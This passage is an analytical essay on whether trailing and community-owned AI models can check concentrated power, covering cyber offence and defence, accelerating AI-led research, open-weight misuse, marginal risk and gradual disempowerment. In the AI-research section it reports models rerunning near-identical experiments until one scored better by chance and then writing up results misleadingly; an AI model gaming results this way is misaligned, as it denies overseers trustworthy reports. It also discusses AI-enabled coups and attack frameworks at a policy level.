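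The same OpenAI models were much closer on tests by the AI security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on tasks involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%. On the hard challenges, Astra solved 39% and Sol solved 17%, so the older model could already do some serious hacking. Neither solved any in the top tier.

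Long attacks magnify differences like these because the attacker has to get through every stage. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If the steps were independent, a model that succeeded at 98% of them would complete the attack about 52% of the time, while a model that succeeded at 90% would complete it about 3% of the time. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows how a model that is moderately worse at each step can be of little use for a long attack.

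The Zero Energy result has limits too. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same result. Those safeguards are less reassuring if the worry is the company itself or a government that controls it, because whoever holds the weights can run the model without them.

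### What defenders some months behind could do

AISI measured the ability to attack, but a hospital has to defend itself by fixing flaws before someone exploits them, noticing intruders and limiting the damage they do. Some of this work takes less capability than a successful attack.

Much of cyber defence requires no AI. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The real attacks of autumn 2026 suggest this advice still works. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

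Fixing a flaw also removes part of the attacker's advantage, since even the best model can't exploit a flaw that has been fixed. Developers of the Linux kernel, which runs a large share of the world's servers, repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. A clinic with a two-year-old model benefits from those repairs as soon as it installs them.

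But someone has to find the flaws first, and defenders whose models lag behind the attacker's are at a serious disadvantage there. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a defender six months behind, which is about the lag of the best open-weight models in hacking, can complete tasks about 40% as long as the attacker's. For a defender 24 months behind, such as a user of Apertus, the figure is about 3%. Later models beat the projection, so the real gap may be wider.

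Defenders also find AI harder to use. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that they can't yet deploy it as freely as attackers can, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he expected attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep pace. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from an AI agent's mistakes, which may shut down a hospital's intensive care unit but would only waste an attacker's attempt.

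The attacks on Zero Energy succeeded in every completed run despite its good design. A security team might have defended it better, because the median attack took GPT-6.2 Astra more than 15 hours. In that time, people using an older model to read the logs could notice something and disconnect machines, though the result doesn't show whether they would notice soon enough.

A hospital using a model some months behind the frontier can therefore defend itself against most of today's attackers, provided that someone with a frontier model is finding flaws in the hospital's software and suppliers repair them quickly. It would fare much worse against an opponent who has the best model and keeps what it finds secret. The comparison also doesn't apply to every kind of contest. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even a better model is a poor defence, since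 it may not find a cure for a biological agent designed with a slightly weaker one.

### Whether leads compound

So far, leads have been short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October a Claude model and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and Google was closer to the top than it had been since February. Frontier companies limited one another's leads, and no community model was involved.

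Those companies could lose that ability if being ahead starts to make the leader advance faster. The obvious way this could happen is through AI that does AI research. Pilz and colleagues suggested in a 2023 footnote that developers with good enough models could use growing numbers of automated workers to improve chips and algorithms.

A lead compounds in this way only if AI speeds up research a great deal and rivals don't get the same help. Rivals can usually buy the leader's public model, but they fall behind if the leader keeps a stronger model for itself or restricts how customers use the public one, as Anthropic did when it limited Fable 5's help with training frontier models.

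#### Faster gains in pretraining

Pretraining is the text-prediction stage of training, and its loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of further advances in training methods as early as 2027.

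A sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in ability. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good answers. Loss doesn't reflect that stage at all, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later note by METR, adds that two broader measures of capability show no matching break in trend. Epoch AI's index rose only about twice as fast in 2026 as it had before.

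The acceleration also has a more ordinary explanation. A contributor to the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then applied two years of human research and a backlog of computing power all at once. OpenAI's own data are consistent with this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If OpenAI was catching up with its own plans, the rapid progress will end.

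#### AI-led research at Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to measure the mechanism directly. It estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The figure was below 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. One Claude model then studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and another rated how much of it was automated. Claude collaborated with people or led them on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

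A company that uses its own product to grade its own research may get a flattering answer. Even if Claude leads a large share of the tasks, that doesn't necessarily make progress much faster. If it leads the easy quarter of the work, people may still spend most of their time on the rest.

METR therefore looked at the pace of progress itself. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff had unusually deep access, concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and automation was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

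Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. That reason is some evidence for the objection, because if Anthropic is right, it knows things about faster research that the developers behind it don't, and it intends to keep them secret.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what a doubling would imply. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

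- Progress comes from more compute as well as better methods. If better methods alone are to double the overall pace, they have to improve two to three times as fast.
- Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Labour then has to increase by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times.
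- Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the increase has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for late 2026 is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. If better AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it, a naive projection of Cotra's figures reaches superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But her third step also shows that progress could fall short of this if discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them, because each round of improvement would then be smaller than the one before.

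#### Evidence that AI still falls short at research

Epoch AI tested whether models can do research by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked them to invent a new method for the later stage of training. It compared their results with a recent method that human researchers had published and the models had never seen.

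GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, then wrote up the results misleadingly. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training still failed to match it, so carrying out ideas was an obstacle as well as coming up with them.

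This was one problem in one area, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. *FrontierML* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test in November, in which five models fell below the target on 25 research problems.

Epoch AI's finding and METR's are compatible because Epoch AI asked whether AI can replace a researcher, while METR asked whether researchers with AI get more done. AI that writes code can help a scientist test far more ideas in a week, even if it never has a good idea itself. A lead can therefore compound to some extent without an automated scientist, but people limit the pace as long as they have to supply the ideas and check the results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, AI agents used by the company's researchers did 3.1 working days of effort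 for every eight hours of human work. It also reports that hard-to-automate tasks and scarce compute could hold back further gains.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different doubt in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about the same factor, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's acceleration came with the first reasoning models, before AI agents were much help with research. Anthropic's may have come later from the same change in training. If so, each company made a single jump, and OpenAI lost its lead when Anthropic made its jump.

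#### What compounding would do to the lag

If leads were compounding, followers' lags should grow. Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader and both advance at the same pace. If the leader then doubles its pace and the follower doesn't, the follower will be eight months behind a year later. If both double their pace instead, the lag shrinks to two months, but the gap in ability stays the same.

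The best open-weight models stayed roughly three to four months behind the public frontier while the frontier sped up, which falls between the two cases. Their developers sped up too, but the gap in ability still grew. On this evidence, leading companies' advantages are widening modestly, and there is no sign yet of one company pulling away from all the others. But the figures cover only released models, and a runaway lead would probably begin with a model that its developer did not release.

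Community developers are in a weaker position than Moonshot. A team that can buy good AI assistance but has a fixed share of one public supercomputer would soon run short of compute for experiments. Under Cotra's assumptions, ten times the labour with the same compute makes discovery only about three times as fast.

### Sharing early access

People who need frontier AI for defence can sometimes get access to another developer's model, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) describes weekly sessions in which British officials used frontier AI to search the government's public code for flaws. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. These arrangements resemble what Davidson and colleagues recommend, and they make a community's own lag less important, because a hospital cooperative that can search its systems with the best current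 model doesn't need to have trained it.

The weakness of shared access is that the frontier company decides who gets it, unless the law compels the company to share. A company whose leaders meant to seize power would not lend out the system they planned to use. Sharing with the government alone could make matters worse, since heads of state and military officials are among the people who Davidson and colleagues worry might seize power.

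A safer arrangement would include recipients who answer to neither the company nor the executive, such as a legislature's own technical staff, independent testers and member-owned bodies. Community-owned bodies could fill this role whatever the quality of their own models. A hospital cooperative, for example, reports to its members and has its own reason to look for danger. It would need staff who can test a frontier system competently, and projects such as Apertus train people to do this.

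### Courts, legislatures and staff

Some opponents of a seizure of power can resist it without a rival model. A court that couldn't hack a company can still order it to hand over its records. A legislature can cut off funding, demand outside audits or ban particular uses of AI. Engineers can refuse to build something, or tell a journalist about it.

People who check concentrated power rely on legal authority, evidence and the willingness of others to obey, and AI mostly helps them with tasks like writing a leaflet. Investigators can search a million documents with a two-year-old model, much as Bajour's journalists in Basel use Apertus to search parliamentary transcripts. The company under investigation might gain an advantage by using a better model to hide its tracks or argue its case, but a judge's order would still bind it.

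A court ruling binds the losing side only while officials and police are prepared to enforce it, and *AI-enabled coups* describes how a small group could do without them. Courts and employees are therefore strongest while powerful people still depend on human staff. Anthropic's leaders clearly still depended on theirs in August 2026, when Claude carried out none of the measured research entirely alone, but the share it led had risen from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Armies and ministries may automate more slowly than an AI company. Legislatures that want soldiers and civil servants to remain a check on power need to limit AI in those jobs before it replaces the people who could refuse an order.

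## Whether trailing projects spread capabilities without reducing structural risk

When a community publishes a model, anyone can use it, including people who want to hack the community's hospitals. Critics of trailing projects worry about such misuse, and they also argue that wider ownership doesn't remove the competition that pushes companies and governments to take risks. Either criticism could be right without the other. For example, a cooperative could prevent misuse of its model by never releasing it, but its members' employers would still have the same reasons to replace them with AI.

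### Attacks that use open models

The clearest recent account of misuse is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November 2026 blog post from the NCSC. It describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model plan and carry out an attack with ordinary hacking tools. Security testers originally used these frameworks to probe their clients' defences. According to Martin, the agency said they work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the most prominent framework, against the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

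The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on someone else's servers, so it is hard to tell how much harm comes from open weights. If every open model vanished, some attackers would pay a reseller instead, and others would be deterred by the price or the risk of discovery. Martin gives no figures for how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. The attacks increased around the time GLM-5.3 came out, but older models could probably also have found weaknesses such as forgotten access keys.

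Open models are also better at some parts of hacking than others. In an independent evaluation reported by Lawfare, an American national-security publication, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was competitive with closed models released one or two months earlier on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. That weakness matters less to a gang scanning thousands of networks for careless mistakes than to one attacking a well-defended bank.

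Opponents of open weights point out that nobody can monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, replies that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the attackers people fear were never customers. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which supports open models. The illegal resellers weaken his reply, because attackers do buy access through them, and a company that notices the abuse can close the account. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, compares imperfect safeguards to keeping a pistol in a locked cabinet instead of on the table, since a determined thief can force the lock but fewer people will try.

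Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer that releases a model's weights can't trace how people use the model, stop them from removing its safeguards or make them install a fix. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they train the model further on harmless data. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models take so much compute and expertise to run and modify that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Some of these researchers work for Z.ai, which releases such models, so they have a stake in how regulators treat open weights.

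Nobody knows how much harm open weights add overall. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the field's uncertainties, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic data on how common or severe most AI harms are.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do without it. Let *A* be the ability of the best model that attackers can already get, and *C* the ability of a newly published one. Attackers will use whichever is better, so the release improves their best option by

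max(*A*, *C*) − *A*.

Releasing an open model adds no risk of misuse unless it is more capable than the open models already available. Apertus was well behind companies' open-weight models when it launched, so it probably gave hackers almost nothing they didn't already have. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models close to the frontier in dangerous skills, partly to avoid burdening other developers.

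The same formula applies to a hospital looking for a fallback. Suppose it can already download a company's model worth 60 units a year, and a community publishes one worth 40. The hospital's best fallback is still worth 60. So if Apertus is harmless because attackers already have Kimi, then, judged by ability alone, it adds no bargaining power either. A community model good enough to improve the hospital's best option might also improve the attackers' best option.

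Hospitals and attackers often want different things from a model. Ticino valued knowing what Apertus was trained on, but an attacker has no use for that information or for a vote on how the developers run the project. Ownership, documentation and reliable maintenance can make a community model more valuable to honest users without making it more dangerous. Language coverage is less clear-cut, because a model that writes good Romansh could help a fraudster impersonate a village bank, and a standard hacking test wouldn't detect that danger.

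Marginal risk can also be misleading when each developer compares its model only with the latest release. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% better than the best one available, each can truthfully say it added little, yet together they have raised attackers' ability by 63%. A community would face this problem only if it caught up with the companies, perhaps because they had stopped publishing weights. It would then need the kind of testing that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for, in which testers train an open model for harmful purposes to find out what attackers could do with it.

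### Sharing a hosted model instead

A community can own an AI model without publishing its weights. A hospital cooperative could run a model on its own servers, give each member an account and let members vote on the rules for using it. MIDATA's members already control their health data in a similar way.

If the cooperative hosts a model that anyone can download, keeping its own service private does nothing to stop misuse. Keeping it private helps only when the cooperative has added a dangerous capability, for instance by training a model to find flaws in medical equipment.

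| What users may want | Members share a hosted model | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| To stop an abuser | The cooperative closes the account | Nobody can take back the copy |
| To repair a fault | The cooperative repairs it for everyone | Each user has to install the new version |
| To inspect the model | Members and invited auditors can | Any researcher can |
| To keep data away from the host | Members have to trust the cooperative | Users can run the model themselves |
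| To carry on if the host closes | Only those who hold a copy can | Everyone with a copy can |
| To leave after a dispute | Members leave without the model | Users take their copy with them |

The last two rows matter most for checking power, because hosting creates a new gatekeeper. If a faction took over the cooperative's board, or a government ordered the servers shut down, the hospitals would be as helpless as Fable 5's users were in June 2026. The hospitals could reduce this risk by leaving encrypted copies with several members and agreeing in advance when to unlock them, though someone could steal or leak a copy.

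Outsiders would lose more than members. A clinic that never joined would have no fallback, and the cooperative's price would limit what a frontier company could charge only if the customer were free to join. Independent researchers would also lose, because some research on models' internal workings requires direct access to the weights.

### What structural risk means

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes structural risks from misuse and accidents. People who study misuse or accidents usually look for someone who could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Structural risk comes from the incentives and competition that everyone involved faces, so the danger often stays about the same even if one person acts differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set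 off the slide.

Their example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. The car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also trying to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. A more cautious engineer might have left the brake on, but would have been under the same pressure.

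Trailing models could intensify the race between frontier companies or slow it. Cheap open models reduce what frontier companies earn from older abilities, so these companies may race harder for new ones and take more risks. Lower profits could also make investors less willing to pay for the race. Artzi thinks open models probably undermine the very high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, but frontier progress sped up in 2026 even as open models gained users.

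Some open developers may depend on the race continuing. Frontier companies accuse them of distillation, or training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Artzi points out that, if this is true, open developers largely rely on research that closed companies paid for. A slowdown at the frontier would then slow open developers too.

Tse and colleagues leave systemic risks out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make those risks worse than closed weights do. This is some reassurance about releasing models, but critics can accept it and still argue that spreading AI does not reduce those risks.

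### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a structural risk that requires no coup, accident or sudden leap in AI. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have broadly served people because they needed people to function. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence them by being needed, since companies depend on workers and customers, and governments on taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken.

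In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people buy things with money they earn from work. If AI replaced their work and nobody shared out the proceeds, companies would have less reason to produce what people want. Governments might also neglect their people if they lived on taxes from automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which rely less on taxing their citizens because they have income such as oil revenue. Automated police would also make governments less afraid of protests.

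Losing influence in one area can make it harder to keep in another. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the money lobbying for laws that favour automation. Attempts to help can also move the problem elsewhere. If the government pays an income to everyone who loses a job to AI, people become dependent on the government at the same time as it stops needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and don't estimate how likely this outcome is. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to do others, so the argument depends on AI eventually doing nearly all mental work better or more cheaply than people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for a third of their work, workers would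 keep much of their influence. But a good job market would not prove that people were safe, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

### A thousand worker-owned firms

Suppose workers already owned everything. A thousand bookkeeping firms compete, each with a hundred members who do the work, share the profits and elect the board. Then AI becomes able to do the bookkeeping. The table gives invented figures for each member's yearly income, in thousands.

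| | Other firms keep human bookkeepers | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps human bookkeepers | 50 | 0 |
| This firm automates | 70 | 40 |

A firm that automates first can undercut the others and win their clients, while a firm that holds out loses its clients and closes. Whatever the others do, each firm's members earn more by automating, so all the firms automate. Competition then passes most of the savings on to clients, and members' incomes fall from 50 to 40. Investors would have made the same choice. If one firm refused on principle, the other 999 would still automate, which is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean when they say that changing one participant's behaviour may barely change the risk.

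The members do keep an income, which is a large advantage over bookkeepers employed by an investor-owned firm, who would lose their wages and receive no profits. Many people would be glad to get 40 without working instead of 50 for a full-time job. The money comes from the members' own firms, so they also don't depend on a government allowance. But if all the firms rent the same frontier model, its supplier can raise the price until little of the 40 is left. A community-owned model that trails the frontier but can do bookkeeping would help the members keep that income.

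Members also keep their votes, though they may have fewer useful choices. They can decide how to spend the profits or replace the board, but if they vote to have people check every important decision, their firm becomes slower and more expensive than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to those that hand more control to AI.

Members lose the power to cause trouble by stopping work. If human bookkeepers strike, their clients soon struggle to pay staff and file taxes. After automation, clients wouldn't notice a strike. The members could threaten to switch off the machines instead, but clients would move to another firm unless most of the thousand joined in. Owners are also more vulnerable to seizure than workers, because a government can take over a firm and keep its machines running, but it cannot confiscate a bookkeeper's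 skill.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) expects humans to lose power in a competitive AI economy even if they start out owning all the capital. He compares these human owners to the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. In Kulveit and colleagues' retelling, England's landowners began in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

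Noticing the problem isn't enough for the bookkeepers to solve it, though an optimist could argue that human owners would see things going badly and tell their AI systems to do something else. All 100,000 members could understand the table and still vote to automate, because no firm can afford to stop alone. The firms would need to act together. Worker ownership may help a little, because the people who vote in each firm are the ones whose influence is at stake, whereas investors might be content with the profits.

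### The case for spreading AI and its ownership

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine start from nearly the same fear as Kulveit and colleagues. They expect AI that can do everyone's job to remove powerful people's reasons to invest in the population, much as oil wealth has done in some countries. But they are more hopeful about diffusion, or putting AI in as many hands as possible.

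The plan has two stages. While AI still needs human help, developers should build tools that make people more productive instead of systems that replace them. This would keep workers valuable for longer and give more of them time to acquire skills, savings and a share of the AI economy. Later, when AI outcompetes most people at work, they would rely on what they own. People might each have AI agents that follow their judgement and earn money for them. The state would tax people's income instead of the agents' activities, so it would still have some reason to care how its citizens were doing.

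Models behind the frontier have a clear role in this plan. Drago and Laine worry about a period when a system that can do a skilled job costs about $20,000 a year. An employer could afford to replace a worker with it, but the worker couldn't afford one to start a business. Cheap open models would shorten that period. Small firms could also train such models on local knowledge that large companies lack.

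Drago and Laine take misuse seriously partly because, after a catastrophe involving AI, a government might put all advanced AI under one authority, which would then be hard to restrain. They therefore want better defences first, such as rewriting insecure software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The two charges against trailing projects are connected, because a serious attack with any open model could lead to restrictions on all of them, even if a community model added little danger by itself. Frontier companies would then face less competition.

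They accept that tools for human workers are only a temporary answer. In 2025 they expected people to keep an advantage on long, vaguely defined tasks for at least a few years. Frontier AI progress has sped up since then, so there may be less time to spread ownership than they hoped.

Ownership may also become more concentrated over time. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that rich people's capital grows faster because they save more and can get better returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. If small and large investors each start with half of an economy's capital and reinvest everything, with the small ones earning 4% a year and the large ones 7%, the small investors' share falls to 30% after 30 years. This would matter more in an automated economy,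 where most income comes from capital rather than work.

A cooperative fund could reduce the gap by pooling small holdings and hiring equally good managers, but it couldn't make poorer members save as much as rich ones. But Drago and Laine want stronger democratic institutions as well as ownership, and they suggest sovereign wealth funds that own shares in automated companies and pay part of the returns directly to citizens.

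### What would let small owners change the rules

A 2024 essay for Chatham House, the British international affairs institute, argues that concentration of power "can only be mitigated by measures to decentralize and democratize access" to AI. The thousand bookkeeping firms are already decentralised and democratic, yet competition still determines what they do. To change the result, they would have to agree on rules and enforce them.

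Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the participants in such an agreement have to define the problem in much the same way, decide what to allow, have the technical means to check compliance and be able to punish anyone who breaks the rules. The firms might agree, for example, to each keep enough trained bookkeepers to check the AI and take over from it. In the table, a firm that breaks a ban on automation gains 20 per member as long as the others comply, so the penalty would have to exceed that gain.

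A federation of the firms could punish rule-breakers by cutting off their access to something they need, such as a shared AI model. This works only if the model is hosted, since an expelled firm would keep any weights it had downloaded, and only if the firm can't get something as good elsewhere. As long as Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download, losing access to a community model two years behind the frontier would be no punishment. The federation would need some other hold over its members, such as a shared pension fund or contracts with large clients.

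Firms outside the federation are a harder problem, because an investor-owned company that automated fully while the thousand firms held back could take their clients. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries face the same problem, since rules that limit AI's influence usually have an economic cost and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. The federation would therefore need a law that applied to everyone. It might also need an exemption from competition law, since an agreement among rivals to limit automation could look like a cartel. American farm cooperatives won such an exemption in 1922.

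The best-known existing bodies do only part of this. The International Cooperative Alliance can lobby governments, but it has no shared AI service whose use it could restrict. The 35 companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open models showed that AI businesses can organise quickly to influence a government. Washington decided that summer not to ban open weights, though the letter may not have been why. But the signatories included Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Nvidia's chief executive promoted the letter. Artzi suggests that Nvidia benefits when many customers train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Defending open models served these companies' interests, but limiting automation would cost many of them money.

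Krikorian's comparison with farmers is closer to what the bookkeepers would need. Farmers had bought their tractors outright, but that gave them little power over the software inside, which the manufacturer controlled. According to Krikorian, it took years of lawsuits, and action by the Federal Trade Commission in July 2026, to begin loosening that control.

The bookkeepers would be most likely to win such a fight before their firms automate, while a strike could still hurt the firms. They would also have to decide who counts as a member afterwards. If people can join only by working for a firm, nobody new will join once the work is gone, and the bookkeepers' children will have neither jobs nor votes. A federation open to everyone in a town, or to everyone who used its services, would have more voters behind it when it asked for a law.
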